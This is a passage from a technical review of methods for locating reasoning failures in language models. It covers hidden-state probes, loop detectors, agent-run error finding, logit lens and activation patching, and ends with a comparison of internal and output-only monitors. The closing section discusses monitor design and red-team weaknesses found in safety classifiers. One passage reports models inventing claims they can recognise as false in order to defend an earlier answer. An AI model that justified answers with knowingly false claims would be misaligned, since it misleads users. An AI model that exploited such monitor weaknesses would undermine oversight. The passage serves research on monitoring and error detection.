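In the seating example, the first rule picks the step that treats the table as a row. If the model often rereads the question and notices the mistake, it can still reach a correct answer after that step, so the second rule picks a later one. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the first rule when prompting a model to find the error in its own failed solution.

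Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, apply the second rule. They estimate V, the chance of success after each step, by restarting the model, as Shen and colleagues did with agents. The best chance still to come is

V*(t) = the largest V at step t or any later step

and the failing step is the first one where V* is 0.1 or less. Apart from the threshold, this is the same as the "point of no return". If V after steps 0 to 5 is 0.6, 0.5, 0.05, 0.3, 0 and 0, then V* is 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0. The failing step is step 4, not step 2, because the model partly recovered at step 3. A monitor running at step 2 could not know that this recovery was coming, so even a perfect estimate of V would not always identify the failing step in time.

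### GeoReason

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, use human labels for each step and treat every step after the first error as incorrect too. Their method, GeoReason, turns each step into one vector by averaging its tokens' hidden states at the last layer. A solution is then a path through the space of hidden states.

The method then looks for directions in which first errors stand out from correct steps. These are the 16 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of

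M = (μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ + C₁ − C₀

where μ₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of first-error steps, and μ₀ and C₀ are those of correct steps. Suppose the two means are equal, first errors have variances of 9 and 4 along two axes, and correct steps have variances of 8 and 1. First errors vary most along the first axis, but so do correct steps. The differences are 1 and 3, so GeoReason prefers the second axis.

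Let z(t) be the position of step t along the chosen directions. GeoReason measures how the path moves:

velocity = ‖z(t) − z(t−1)‖

acceleration = ‖z(t) − 2z(t−1) + z(t−2)‖

change of direction = the cosine of the angle between the last two moves

If four steps lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 3), the third step has a velocity of 1, an acceleration of 0 and a cosine of 1, because the path continues straight. The fourth has a velocity of 3, an acceleration of 3.16 and a cosine of 0, because the path turns at a right angle. A small neural network combines these numbers with measures of position and estimates the probability that each step is wrong. The first step whose probability exceeds a threshold is the predicted error.

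This version, called the *teacher*, can't be deployed because it requires the labels it is supposed to predict. It first subtracts the average of the solution's correct steps from every step. The *student* is a recurrent network trained to reproduce the teacher's scores and the labels from the step vectors alone. It requires no labels when it runs, but it reads the solution in both directions, so it can run only after the solution is finished.

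The table gives the AUROC for classifying steps and the accuracy in finding the first error:

| Dataset | Teacher AUROC | Student AUROC | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Entropy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench (mathematics) | 0.910 | 0.750 | 68.7% | 34.4% | 46.3% |
| PRM800K (mathematics) | 0.985 | 0.998 | 88.4% | 92.9% | 43.8% |
| HaluEval | 0.940 | 0.884 | 68.7% | 78.6% | 42.3% |
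| TruthfulQA | 0.960 | 0.965 | 93.2% | 96.8% | 68.5% |

On ProcessBench, the student located fewer first errors than token entropy did. Its best results on mathematics come from PRM800K, but a step's position may explain part of them. Every step after an error counts as incorrect, so late steps are more often labeled incorrect, and the student can detect how close a step is to the end. Alvarez and Baheri compared GeoReason with entropy, perplexity, a linear probe and LLM-Check, but not with position or length, and length alone nearly separates correct from hallucinated answers in HaluEval. The accuracy figures also have a high baseline, since LLM-Check reached 49% on PRM800K with an AUROC of 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

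The teacher's scores are hard to interpret because subtracting the average of the correct steps leaks the labels. The average includes each correct step, so correct steps end up closer to it than wrong ones even if the hidden states are random noise. On pure noise with 16 dimensions, distance from the average would have an AUROC of about 0.84 with four correct steps and about 0.65 with ten. Alvarez and Baheri treat the teacher as an upper bound that shows how much signal the hidden states contain, but some of its accuracy could come from this leak.

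### Transfer and the margin assumption

A student trained and tested on the same language model had an AUROC of about 0.94. When Alvarez and Baheri tested it on a different model, the AUROC fell to between 0.33 and 0.59. The teacher stayed between 0.90 and 0.92, which is what one would expect if it relied partly on the leak, since the leak is the same in every model. They also left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it:

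| Dataset left out | Teacher AUROC | Student AUROC | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 0.592 | 0.625 | 54.2% | 38.7% |
| PRM800K | 0.690 | 0.513 | 49.8% | 9.7% |
| HaluEval | 0.867 | 0.583 | 69.5% | 59.8% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.913 | 0.514 | 89.0% | 50.4% |

The teacher's score on ProcessBench fell from 0.910 to 0.592, below the student's, although Alvarez and Baheri describe the teacher's transfer as stable. The student's accuracy on ProcessBench was slightly higher without that dataset in its training data (38.7%) than with it (34.4%), so the student had learned little from it about where errors begin.

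They argue that the student fails because it learns how a particular model and dataset encode text, along with the signs of error. Individual coordinates of a hidden state have no shared meaning across models, so a rule learned on Qwen's coordinates doesn't apply to Llama's. They also prove that the student must pick the same step as the teacher if the two scores at every step differ by less than the teacher's smallest distance from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the teacher's scores are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, so the smallest distance is 0.2. If the student gives the second step 0.55 and matches the teacher elsewhere, its average error is only 0.08, but it picks the wrong step. Training that reduces the average error therefore doesn't guarantee the right location. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so breaking it makes the student's failure possible but not certain.

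A second theorem concerns the location of the first error. It scores each step by its average squared distance from correct transitions, and it assumes that the first error raises this score at least a margin γ above the average for correct steps. With the threshold halfway up the margin, the chance of finding the right step is at least

1 − a − b − (τ − 1)q

Here a is the chance that the estimated scores are off by more than γ/4, b is the chance that the first error misses the margin, τ is the position of the first error, and q is an upper limit on the chance that a correct step is γ/4 above average. If a and b are 0.05, q is 0.01 and the first error is at step 11, the guarantee is 80%. It weakens as τ grows because each correct step before the error could trigger a false alarm.

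The theorem assumes that the first error looks unusual, which is what a detector most needs to establish. A fluent but wrong plan might look normal. Alvarez and Baheri report that 84% of first-error steps lay more than one standard deviation from the correct ones, compared with 41% of later steps. That threshold is low, since about a third of normally distributed values exceed it even in one dimension. The drop to 41% still supports looking for the first crossing, because the path seems to move back towards normal after an error.

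### Tracking an error through a long solution

Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, score a solution sentence by sentence as the model writes it. A step label marks each sentence that introduces something false or unsupported, and a prefix label marks every point where the reasoning so far rests on an uncorrected error. Suppose the second sentence of a solution is false, the third follows from it, and the fourth corrects it. Only the second gets the step label, but both the second and third get the prefix label.

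Claude 4.5 assigned the labels for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, using the correctness of the final answer as a guide. The labels may therefore reflect how a solution ended, which is information not available to a monitor running during generation.

The step probe averages the hidden states within the current sentence, giving the last token about 2.7 times the weight of the first. In an average over the whole text so far, new errors have less effect as the text grows. Restricting the average to one sentence raised the AUROC from 0.823 to 0.878 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.904 to 0.933 for a distilled DeepSeek model. A second probe estimates the prefix label from the same average and the step score, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.88 over all steps.

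At the end of a solution, the prefix probe correctly classified 78% of Llama's answers. But about 73% of Llama's answers were hallucinated, so flagging every answer would have been nearly as accurate. The result for the DeepSeek model is more impressive, because the probe was 88% accurate when only 48% of the answers were hallucinated.

Early errors matter most for finding an onset, and the step probe missed most of them. Its recall was between 0.31 and 0.34 in the first third of Llama's solutions, versus over 0.80 in the last third. Lu and colleagues attribute the low early recall partly to weaker evidence. However, the probe ranked early sentences better than late ones, with an AUROC of 0.89 in the first third and 0.82 in the last. Errors are rarer in early sentences, which keeps the estimated probabilities below the fixed threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold for these sentences would catch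 more errors but also raise more false alarms.

In the examples Lu and colleagues examined, the prefix score rose quickly after an error but fell only after several correct sentences. This may be due more to the probe's training than to the language model. The training penalises a prefix score that is lower than the step score but not one that is higher, so it encourages only fast rises.

### Predicting failure without locating it

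A hidden state can carry information about failure from the start of a solution. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first step alone had an AUROC of 0.787 for predicting whether the solution would fail, almost as high as a probe on the whole solution. For a distilled 7B reasoning model, the AUROC was 0.686. The question's difficulty could produce such a signal before any mistake occurs, and a signal present from the first step cannot show which step is wrong.

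Subhnil and colleagues directly tested locating where reasoning goes wrong, using hard mathematics problems and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their probe for predicting whether the final answer is correct had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often sentences backtrack, reached 0.78 and 0.77.

The probe did worst on solutions that became unrecoverable partway through, the failures most relevant here. For the 8B model, it rated 81% of them as probably correct, compared with 47% of wrong solutions that stayed recoverable throughout. A different probe on the same hidden states, trained on the success rates of restarts, reversed this order. The hidden states therefore contain information about the type of failure, but what a probe extracts depends on how it is trained.

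Neither kind of information was enough to find the failing step. Failing steps tend to come late, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that predicts a late step from the solution's length alone. For the 4B model, a probe trained to point to the failing step beat the rule in none of ten runs, though an average of five such probes beat it under one of two training settings. For the 8B model, they tested only a probe trained to estimate the chance of success, and it did worse than the rule in all five runs. They tested a few probe designs on two layers, so another design might succeed, but the result shows why GeoReason should be compared with predictions based on position and length.

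### Warning before a loop

A loop has a clearer starting point than a flawed plan, at least if we define that point as the first verbatim repeat. Duan and colleagues tried to predict it for "statement loops", in which a model repeats whole sentences. They collected 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. Their method uses a linear classifier to score the average hidden state of each sentence, then adds up the scores with the CUSUM rule. It predicts a loop when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row.

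Across eight reasoning models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of loops early. For those loops, the warning came an average of 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. The detector also raised a false alarm in 24% to 34% of normal responses. Without the requirement that the total stay high, it caught 72% to 86% of loops early, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

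A detector that fired at random in 30% of responses would catch roughly 30% of loops early, given the same amount of text. The real detector does better, but some of its early catches are probably luck. These lucky alarms can also increase the average warning time, because any alarm before the loop counts as a success, however early it comes.

The test sets contained equal numbers of looping and normal responses, but Qwen3 8B produced statement loops on only about 10% of the 700 problems and 1.5% of a general set of graduate-level questions. At 64% recall and a 30% false-alarm rate, about one alarm in five would be real on the first set and one in thirty on the second, so stopping the model at every alarm would interrupt far more normal responses than looping ones.

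The false-alarm rate is also surprisingly high given how Duan and colleagues set the threshold. They set aside 50 normal responses per model for calibration and describe the threshold as one to two times the highest total among them. A new normal response of the same kind should exceed that highest total only about 2% of the time. The normal responses in the test may have differed from those used for calibration. If so, the threshold would need to be reset for each kind of task.

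The early signal seems to come from sentences in which the model doubts itself and tries again, often beginning with "But" or "Wait". These words become more frequent just before a loop, so counting them in the text might give a similar warning. Duan and colleagues compared their detector only with a simpler version of itself, not with a word count.

### Errors in agent runs

Records of agent runs are longer than solutions to mathematics problems, and most attempts to locate errors in them use the text. In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) collected 102 failed runs of coding agents, averaging 52 steps each, and marked the earliest step where a correction would have led to success. Replacing the first step with the finished solution would often meet this definition, so the annotators counted a step only if the agent had settled on a wrong direction there. In 30 runs, they corrected the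 marked step and restarted the agent, and it succeeded every time. Correcting the marked step was therefore enough in those runs, but correcting another step might have worked too.

TrajAudit gives a language model the failed test and a shortened record of the run, and the model can request the parts left out. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit found the exact step that went wrong in 52% of runs, compared with 30% for the best earlier methods, and came within three steps in 66%.

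TrajAudit's accuracy depended heavily on where the error was. Across several language models, it located 19% to 26% of errors that occurred in the first fifth of a run, but 54% to 57% of those in the middle. Of its wrong choices, 81% were too late, by 14.5 steps on average. Wang and colleagues explain that an early error leaves no contrast between good and bad work, because everything after it rests on the same flawed plan. TrajAudit then tends to select the step where the error's effects become visible.

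These scores measure agreement with people who also read the text. When Shen and colleagues defined the decisive step by success rates after restarts, AI judges almost never found it. The two studies used different judges and runs, but the contrast suggests that how the step is defined matters at least as much as the method used to find it.

Hidden states offer another approach. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a detector on about 100 successful runs and no failures. It represents each step by an average hidden state from Qwen3.5 27B, and a small network learns how these vectors evolve in successful runs. The anomaly score is the squared distance between a step's actual vector and the network's reconstruction. The table compares it with GPT-5, which read the text, and with one randomly chosen step per run:

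| Method | Tool-use runs: precision | Tool-use runs: recall | Other agents: precision | Other agents: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state detector | 44% | 48% | 18% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 22% | 18% | 11% | 28% |
| Random step | 28% | 25% | 14% | 14% |

The detector's AUROC was 0.629 on the tool-use runs, only slightly above the 0.589 of a standard anomaly detector that scores each step separately. It was 0.758 on the other agents, which came from a different benchmark. GPT-5 had AUROCs of 0.515 and 0.584, but it returned a set of steps instead of scoring each one, which puts it at a disadvantage on this measure. GPT-5 also did worse than a random choice on the tool-use runs, so beating it there is only weak evidence for the detector.

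Like TrajAudit, the hidden-state detector tends to find an error's consequences instead of its cause. In the unsuccessful cases that Yeh and colleagues examined, it missed the root cause but reliably flagged the step where the agent stated the failure in words. No study has yet compared TrajAudit and a hidden-state detector on the same runs, so their accuracy figures don't show which is better at finding early errors.

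### Whether errors sustain themselves

An early error matters more if it causes later ones. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with false claims. When asked about these claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models therefore often generated claims they could identify as false, to support an answer they had already given.

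Loops also seem to reinforce themselves. Duan and colleagues found that attention goes mostly to the sinks at the start of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once the recent text is repetitive, the repeated tokens receive more attention, which makes another repeat more likely.

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, tested whether hidden states near the start of an answer can cause hallucination. He had Qwen2.5 1.5B give 20 short answers to each of 61 prompts, and 27 prompts produced both correct and hallucinated answers. For eight of these, he replaced one early hidden state in an answer with the corresponding state from an answer of the other kind, then let the model continue. At the most effective layers, a state from a hallucinated answer made 21 of 24 correct answers wrong (87.5%), but a state from a correct answer corrected only 8 of 24 hallucinated ones (33.3%).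 Akarlar concludes that a model falls into hallucination more easily than it recovers.

The comparison lacks an important control. When Akarlar reran the prompts, only 10.4% of the answers were correct. If the transplant just disturbed the model enough to make it generate a new answer, most correct answers would become wrong regardless of which state was transplanted. Transplanting states between two correct answers would test this, but Akarlar ran the equivalent control only for hallucinated answers.

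The evidence that a rescue needs repeated intervention is also weak. The rescue rate at layer 20 rose from 3 in 24 with one transplant to 8 in 24 with four in a row. In another experiment, a single transplant at the same layer and position rescued 7 in 24, so chance could account for most of the rise.

These were short factual answers, where the first word can determine the outcome. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to recover. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) annotated 2,790 runs of agents that search the web and write up an answer. They report that the harmful step is often an early claim that later steps reuse without checking. Even without counting abandoned guesses or mistakes that the agent corrected, they found errors in 36.9% of the successful runs.

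## Finding the layer where the computation goes wrong

Every layer contributes to a wrong token, so a failure can be located by layer as well as by position in the text. Saying that the computation "went wrong at layer 10" can mean that a detector can detect the failure at that layer, that failing runs separate from normal ones there, or that a change there would prevent the failure. The layer can be different for each meaning. In one study, Llama 3.1 8B said that 9.11 was bigger than 9.8. The failing run visibly separated from a correct one at layer 25 of 32, but a change fixed the answer only at layer 10.

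### Layers where a failure can be read

One way to find a readable layer is to train a separate probe on each layer. Binkowski and colleagues did this with LapEigvals, their detector based on sink scores and self-attention. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0.1, with layers numbered from 0 to 31:

| Dataset | Best layer | Best layer alone | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 15 | 0.757 | 0.836 |
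| HaluEvalQA | 14 | 0.793 | 0.867 |
| NQ-Open | 20 | 0.711 | 0.793 |
| SQuADv2 | 29 | 0.733 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | 31 | 0.780 | 0.872 |
| TruthfulQA | 20 | 0.764 | 0.822 |

The best layer varies from the middle of the model to the end, and it can change even when the questions stay the same. For NQ-Open, it moved from layer 20 at the lower temperature to layer 31 at temperature 1, although a higher temperature also changes which answers are wrong. On TruthfulQA at the lower temperature, four attention features worked best at layers 7, 20, 21 and 28. The best layer therefore depends on the combination of model, dataset and feature, and is weak evidence of where an error arises.

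Using all layers raised the AUROC by 5 to 9 points over the best of the 32 single layers, even though picking the best one favors the single-layer figures. Binkowski and colleagues conclude that information about hallucination is spread over many layers. That is likely, but the layers could carry the same signal with different noise, and much of the gain could come from averaging out that noise. For example, if two layers each had an AUROC of 0.78 and their errors were independent, averaging their scores would give about 0.86.

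Another approach is to train one probe on all layers and examine its weights. Binkowski and colleagues did this for SinkProbe, using the regression that kept only 1% to 4% of the features. They added up the absolute values of the remaining weights in each layer, and the middle and final layers had the largest totals. For Llama 3.2 3B, 38 features remained on GSM8K and 228 on UMWP. The model has 28 layers, so the GSM8K result is based on an average of little more than one feature per layer.

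This kind of regression also tends to keep one of several similar features and drop the others. If layers 12 and 13 had nearly identical sink scores, it might keep only those from layer 12. Layer 13 would then look useless, although a probe could detect the failure there just as well.

### The path from layer to layer

A probe can also use the way a hidden state changes between layers. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, average the hidden states of a reasoning step's tokens at each layer. If h(l) is that average at layer l, they compute two numbers for each pair of neighbouring layers:

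turn(l) = angle between h(l) and h(l+1) / angle between h(first) and h(last)

move(l) = ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(last) − h(first)‖

Suppose a hidden state points at 0°, 30° and 60° in three successive layers. Each turn is 30°, or 0.5 when divided by the 60° between the first and last directions. If the state instead points at 0°, 90° and 60°, it overshoots and comes back, and the turns are 1.5 and 0.5. Zhao and colleagues found more of this volatility in steps that contained a factual error, including when they compared steps of similar length.

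They trained a small neural network on these numbers, using about 4,300 steps from answers to medical exam questions. A GPT model labelled the steps, and two graduate students checked some of the labels. On new medical questions, the network's AUROC was 0.739 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.753 for Llama 3.1 8B. ReProbe, an earlier probe that receives the hidden states themselves, was almost as good, at 0.735 and 0.743. On biology questions from another benchmark, the gap was wider, at 0.727 against 0.679 for Qwen and 0.793 against 0.741 for Llama.

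The researchers also compared ranges of layers in Qwen:

| Layers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0.746 |
| 9–18 | 0.749 |
| 18–27 | 0.730 |
| 7–25 | 0.759 |
| All | 0.756 |

Zhao and colleagues' table suggests that an error can be detected almost equally well from any third of the network. They conclude that the middle layers carry the strongest signal and that early and late layers add noise, but the differences in score are too small to establish this. If the scores come from the 30% of questions set aside for validation, or roughly 1,300 steps, each has a margin of error of about 0.03. For Llama, they also chose layers 6 to 31, which include nearly all the late layers.

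Zhao and colleagues then used the probe to decide when the model should look up evidence and rewrite a step. With Llama, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 57% without lookups to 69%. Looking up evidence at every step gave 70%, but took 7.7 lookups per question instead of 2.2. These results support using the probe as a detector, but they don't show that the error arises in the layers the probe reads, because a lookup changes the text without directly changing those layers.

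### Where two runs separate

To find the layer where failing runs begin to differ from normal ones, a researcher needs examples of both and something to measure in each layer. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (Qian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares hallucinated tokens with tokens that the image supports, in models that reason about images. The two kinds of token differed most in layers 11 to 20, where hallucinated tokens had less mutual information with the image, meaning that their representations and the image's were less predictable from each other. Their attention to the image was also weaker and more spread out.

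Qian and colleagues conclude that the models lose track of the image in these layers. However, they compare different words, such as a hallucinated "Sea" and a supported "Town", so some of the difference could come from the words themselves or their positions in the text. In caption experiments by Chen, Yang and colleagues, attention to the image depended heavily on position. A closer comparison would use two versions of the same question, one that the model answers correctly and one that it gets wrong.

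Sandoval (2025) used such a pair in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*. He reports that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly when the prompt is "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11? Answer:" but answers 9.11 when the same question appears between "Q:" and "A:". To compare the two runs, he used the *logit lens*, introduced in 2020 by a researcher writing as nostalgebraist. It applies the model's output matrix, normally used only after the last layer, to the hidden state of an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there.

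Suppose each hidden state has two numbers, and the output matrix uses the first as the score for "9" and the second as the score for "both". If the hidden state at layer 10 is (0, 1), "both" has a probability of 73%. If it is (3, 1) at layer 20, "9" has a probability of 88%. Computing these probabilities at every layer shows how the prediction develops.

In Sandoval's comparison, both runs looked similarly uncertain until layer 25. There, "9" became the top prediction in the working format, with a probability of 22.2%. In the failing format it had only 0.3%, and the top prediction was "both", with 36.5%. (A figure in the paper gives 58.5% instead of 22.2% for the working format.)

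The correct answer, "9.8", and the wrong answer, "9.11", both begin with the token "9". A rise in its probability can show that the model is about to give a number, but not which one, so it does not establish commitment to the correct answer, as Sandoval interprets it. A better test would continue both runs through "9." and then compare the probabilities of "8" and "11".

The two runs separate much earlier by other measures. Layer 6 showed the largest difference between them in direct contribution to the output scores. Sandoval also used a sparse autoencoder to list the 20 most active features at each layer. The two runs shared only 2 of the 20 at layer 7, but 16 at layer 10 and 12 at layer 25. The prompts contain different tokens, so the runs must differ somewhat from the start, and the layer where they separate depends on which difference one measures.

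The logit lens tends to detect a separation between runs late, because training fits the output matrix to the last layer, and an earlier layer may encode the answer in a form that this matrix can't decode. If the lens shows a separation at layer 25, the runs differ by that layer but may have differed much earlier.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* tests whether a change at a chosen place would alter the outcome. It takes part of a working run and inserts it into a failing one:

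1. Run the model on a prompt that it answers correctly, and store its internal values.
2. Run it on a similar prompt that it gets wrong, and record the scores of the right and wrong answers.
3. Run the failing prompt again, but replace the values at one place, such as the output of one layer's attention heads, with the stored ones.
4. Let the remaining layers continue from there, and record the new scores.
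5. Repeat for other layers, heads and token positions.

If m is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one, the effect of a patch is

recovery = (m_patched − m_failing) / (m_working − m_failing)

If m is 2 in the working run, −3 in the failing run and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 80%, because the patch restores 4 of the 5 points lost. The reverse experiment inserts values from the failing run into the working run to test whether they cause the error. Akarlar patched in both directions, transplanting early hidden states between correct and hallucinated answers.

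A patch can help locate a failure only if it replaces some, not all, of the hidden states after a layer. If both prompts have the same length and the patch replaces the hidden states of all tokens, the later layers receive exactly what they received in the working run. The model then produces the same next token as in that run, whichever layer the researcher chose.

### Patching the decimal comparison

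Sandoval replaced different parts of the failing run with the following results:

| Part replaced | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 4–15 and 20–30 | Incoherent text |
| Attention output | 6–9 | Wrong or ambiguous answer |
| Attention output | 10 | Correct answer |
| Attention output | 11–28 | Wrong answer |
| Feed-forward output | 10 | No repair |

The reverse patch at layer 10 made the working format fail. If these results hold, changing the attention output at layer 25, where the logit lens shows the separation, comes too late.

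Sandoval attributes the incoherent text to "incompatible representation spaces" in the two formats. A simpler explanation is that the patch misaligned the tokens. It matched them by their position from the start, but the failing prompt begins with "Q:", which shifts every later word. The patch would therefore have replaced one word's hidden state with that of a different word. The same mismatch affects the attention patches, so even the successful repair is hard to interpret.

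The reported 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials also provide only about as much evidence for the repair as a single success would. Sandoval used greedy decoding with fixed settings, so every trial repeated the same calculation on the same prompt. Testing different numbers would be more informative. He tried five pairs, but only two produced the error in the failing format. The patch repaired 9.8 versus 9.11 but not 10.9 versus 10.11. An appendix also lists the "Q:" and "A:" prompt as the one that reliably gives the correct answer, which contradicts the main experiment.

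Sandoval reports that patching any eight of the 16 even-numbered attention heads in layer 10 repairs the answer, while patching seven never does and patching odd-numbered heads has no effect. Head numbers are arbitrary labels, so if 16 of the layer's 32 heads were suited to comparing numbers, the chance that they would be exactly the even-numbered ones is about one in 600 million. An error in the code or analysis is a more likely explanation. Sandoval also describes testing every combination of even heads and every combination of odd heads 50 times. That would take about 6.5 million runs, which is hard to fit into the four to five hours he gives for all the experiments.

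The case illustrates how the method works, but the layer 10 result needs independent replication with aligned prompts and many pairs of numbers. Even a successful replication wouldn't show that the fault begins at layer 10. That layer's attention output depends on hidden states from earlier layers, so the patch could be correcting the effects of an earlier fault at layer 6.

### Why a readable layer may not be the cause

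Sandoval also found a signal that seems to accompany the error without causing it. Formatting tokens accounted for 75.6% of layer 10's attention output in failing formats and 59.4% in working ones. A detector could use this difference, but the error remained when Sandoval varied the share between 40% and 60%, a range that includes the normal level.

Signals often remain detectable well after the layer where they first appear, because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it. Information that enters at layer 5 can still be present at layer 30. A probe might read it most easily at layer 30, perhaps because the layers in between have amplified it, but changing that layer could be too late to affect the answer.

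Patching, by contrast, can miss a part of the model that matters, for example when several parts supply the same information. Suppose 16 heads can each supply it and the model needs it from any eight. Removing one head changes nothing because 15 remain, and patching one head into a failing run changes nothing because the model needs seven more. A researcher who tests one head at a time will wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

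Repair by later layers has a similar effect. Suppose layer 10 normally adds 3 points to the right answer's score, and layer 20 adds whatever is needed to bring the total to 4. In a normal run, layer 20 adds 1. If the researcher removes layer 10's contribution, layer 20 adds 4 and the answer stays the same. This makes layer 10 look unimportant, although it normally supplies three-quarters of the score. If the researcher also holds layer 20's contribution at 1, the total falls to 1, which reveals layer 10's effect.

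To guard against both problems, researchers can patch groups of heads as well as single heads, and repeat the test with later layers held fixed. Both measures make the search larger. A layer with 32 heads has 496 possible pairs and more than 10 million possible groups of eight.

A successful repair doesn't identify a unique fault, since several changes may work. Sandoval describes an earlier investigation of the same decimal error that used Monitor, a tool for viewing and adjusting a model's neurons. Monitor's developers reduced the error rate by 21% by turning down neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Those neurons may have led the model to process "9.11" as a date or a verse number. This explanation differs from one that places the fault in layer 10's attention.

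### Disturbances at known places

When an error occurs naturally, nobody knows in advance which layer it started in, so a method's answer is hard to check. Researchers can instead create a disturbance at a chosen place and test whether the method finds it. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues ran a related experiment on eight models with 8 to 36 billion parameters in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026). They showed each model two sentences, disturbed its internal values while it processed one of them, and asked it which sentence it was processing when the disturbance occurred.

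The disturbance was either Gaussian noise or dropout. Gaussian noise adds a random number to each value. Dropout sets each value to zero with probability p and divides the others by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, for example, the values (2, 4, 6, 8) might become (4, 0, 0, 16). When the disturbance was strong enough, every model picked the right sentence about 80% of the time or more, and most reached 100%.

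A model might choose the disturbed sentence whatever the question. To check this, the researchers asked easy questions about content, such as which sentence was about animals. The disturbed sentence was the right answer only half the time. Qwen3 32B still answered more than 95% of these questions correctly at disturbance strengths where it could locate the disturbed sentence perfectly. The models also did not generally assign lower probability to the disturbed sentences, so low probability doesn't explain the result.

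This experiment locates a disturbance in the text, not in the network. The main version disturbed every layer. Another version disturbed only a third of the layers, and disturbing just the first third gave slightly higher accuracy than disturbing all of them. But the task was still to identify the disturbed sentence, so the result doesn't show whether a model or a detector could identify the disturbed layers.

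A test of methods for finding the faulty layer could add noise at layer 12 only, strong enough to change the answer, and compare the result with an undisturbed run of the same prompt, so that the tokens line up exactly. Restoring all the hidden states from the undisturbed run after layer 11 would have no effect, because the noise enters later. Restoring them after layer 12 or any later layer would bring back the original answer, so patching should identify layer 12. The same runs would show whether the logit lens or a set of single-layer probes points to layer 12 or to a later layer where the damage is easier to read. Random guessing would be right about 3% of the time in a 32-layer model.

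Random noise is probably easier to locate than a natural error. A fault introduced by fine-tuning would be more realistic, and training only one layer would give it a known location. But a natural error has no undisturbed run for comparison, because the model's ordinary computation on that prompt fails. The working run has to come from a different prompt, as in the decimal case, so some of the differences between the two runs will be unrelated to the error.

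## Internal signals compared with monitoring the output alone

A monitor that uses hidden states needs access to the model's internals, while a monitor of the output needs only the text and sometimes the token probabilities. It is hard to measure how much accuracy the extra access adds. In an experiment from October 2026, monitors using hidden states from the original run beat the best monitors using states from a slightly altered re-run by at most 0.014 AUROC. The advantage in computation is clearer. Google DeepMind has deployed probes that screen prompts, and Anthropic has tested one on live traffic. These probes use thousands of times less computation than a language model would need.

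### Judging the text

The usual output-only monitor is a second language model, either prompted to look for problems or fine-tuned on labelled examples. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers typically have one frontier model review another's actions and the text in which it plans them. Such a judge works with any model, including one whose weights are private, and it can assess meaning, such as whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. It is also expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that using a model as capable as the monitored one to check every interaction could double the cost.

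A text judge can check a response while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's first system for blocking dangerous answers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), did this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced that system's separate prompt and output classifiers with one that checks each new batch of tokens together with the prompt, because some harmful replies look harmless without it. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance.

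The main weakness of a text judge is that it can miss failures that look normal in the text, like the wrong turns in Shen and colleagues' coding-agent runs.

### Token probabilities and confident loops

A probability monitor adds almost no computation, because the model already computes the probabilities, and it can react at every token. It also depends less on response length than many internal signals do. It is weak at detecting failures that the model generates with high probability.

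Loops are the extreme case. One seemingly natural monitor compares the log-probability of each chosen token with the value expected at that point. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, explain why it fails. The quantity that it adds up is

D = log p(w) + H

where w is the chosen token and H is the entropy. Entropy is the average of −log p over the possible tokens, so D averages zero whenever the program samples from the same distribution, whatever the text is about. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, H is 0.67. D is +0.16 if the program draws the first token and −0.24 if it draws the second, and 0.6 × 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.24 = 0. In a confident loop, the next token has a probability close to 1, so log p, H and D are all close to zero and the total barely moves.

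Ettifouri and colleagues tested this on artificial token streams, 100 of each kind. The log-probability monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams but on only 42% of the confident loops. Their replacement combines a measure of verbatim repetition with sudden rises in entropy and applies a version of the CUSUM rule. It detected every loop and raised no alarms on healthy streams, but the researchers had built the streams to bring out this difference.

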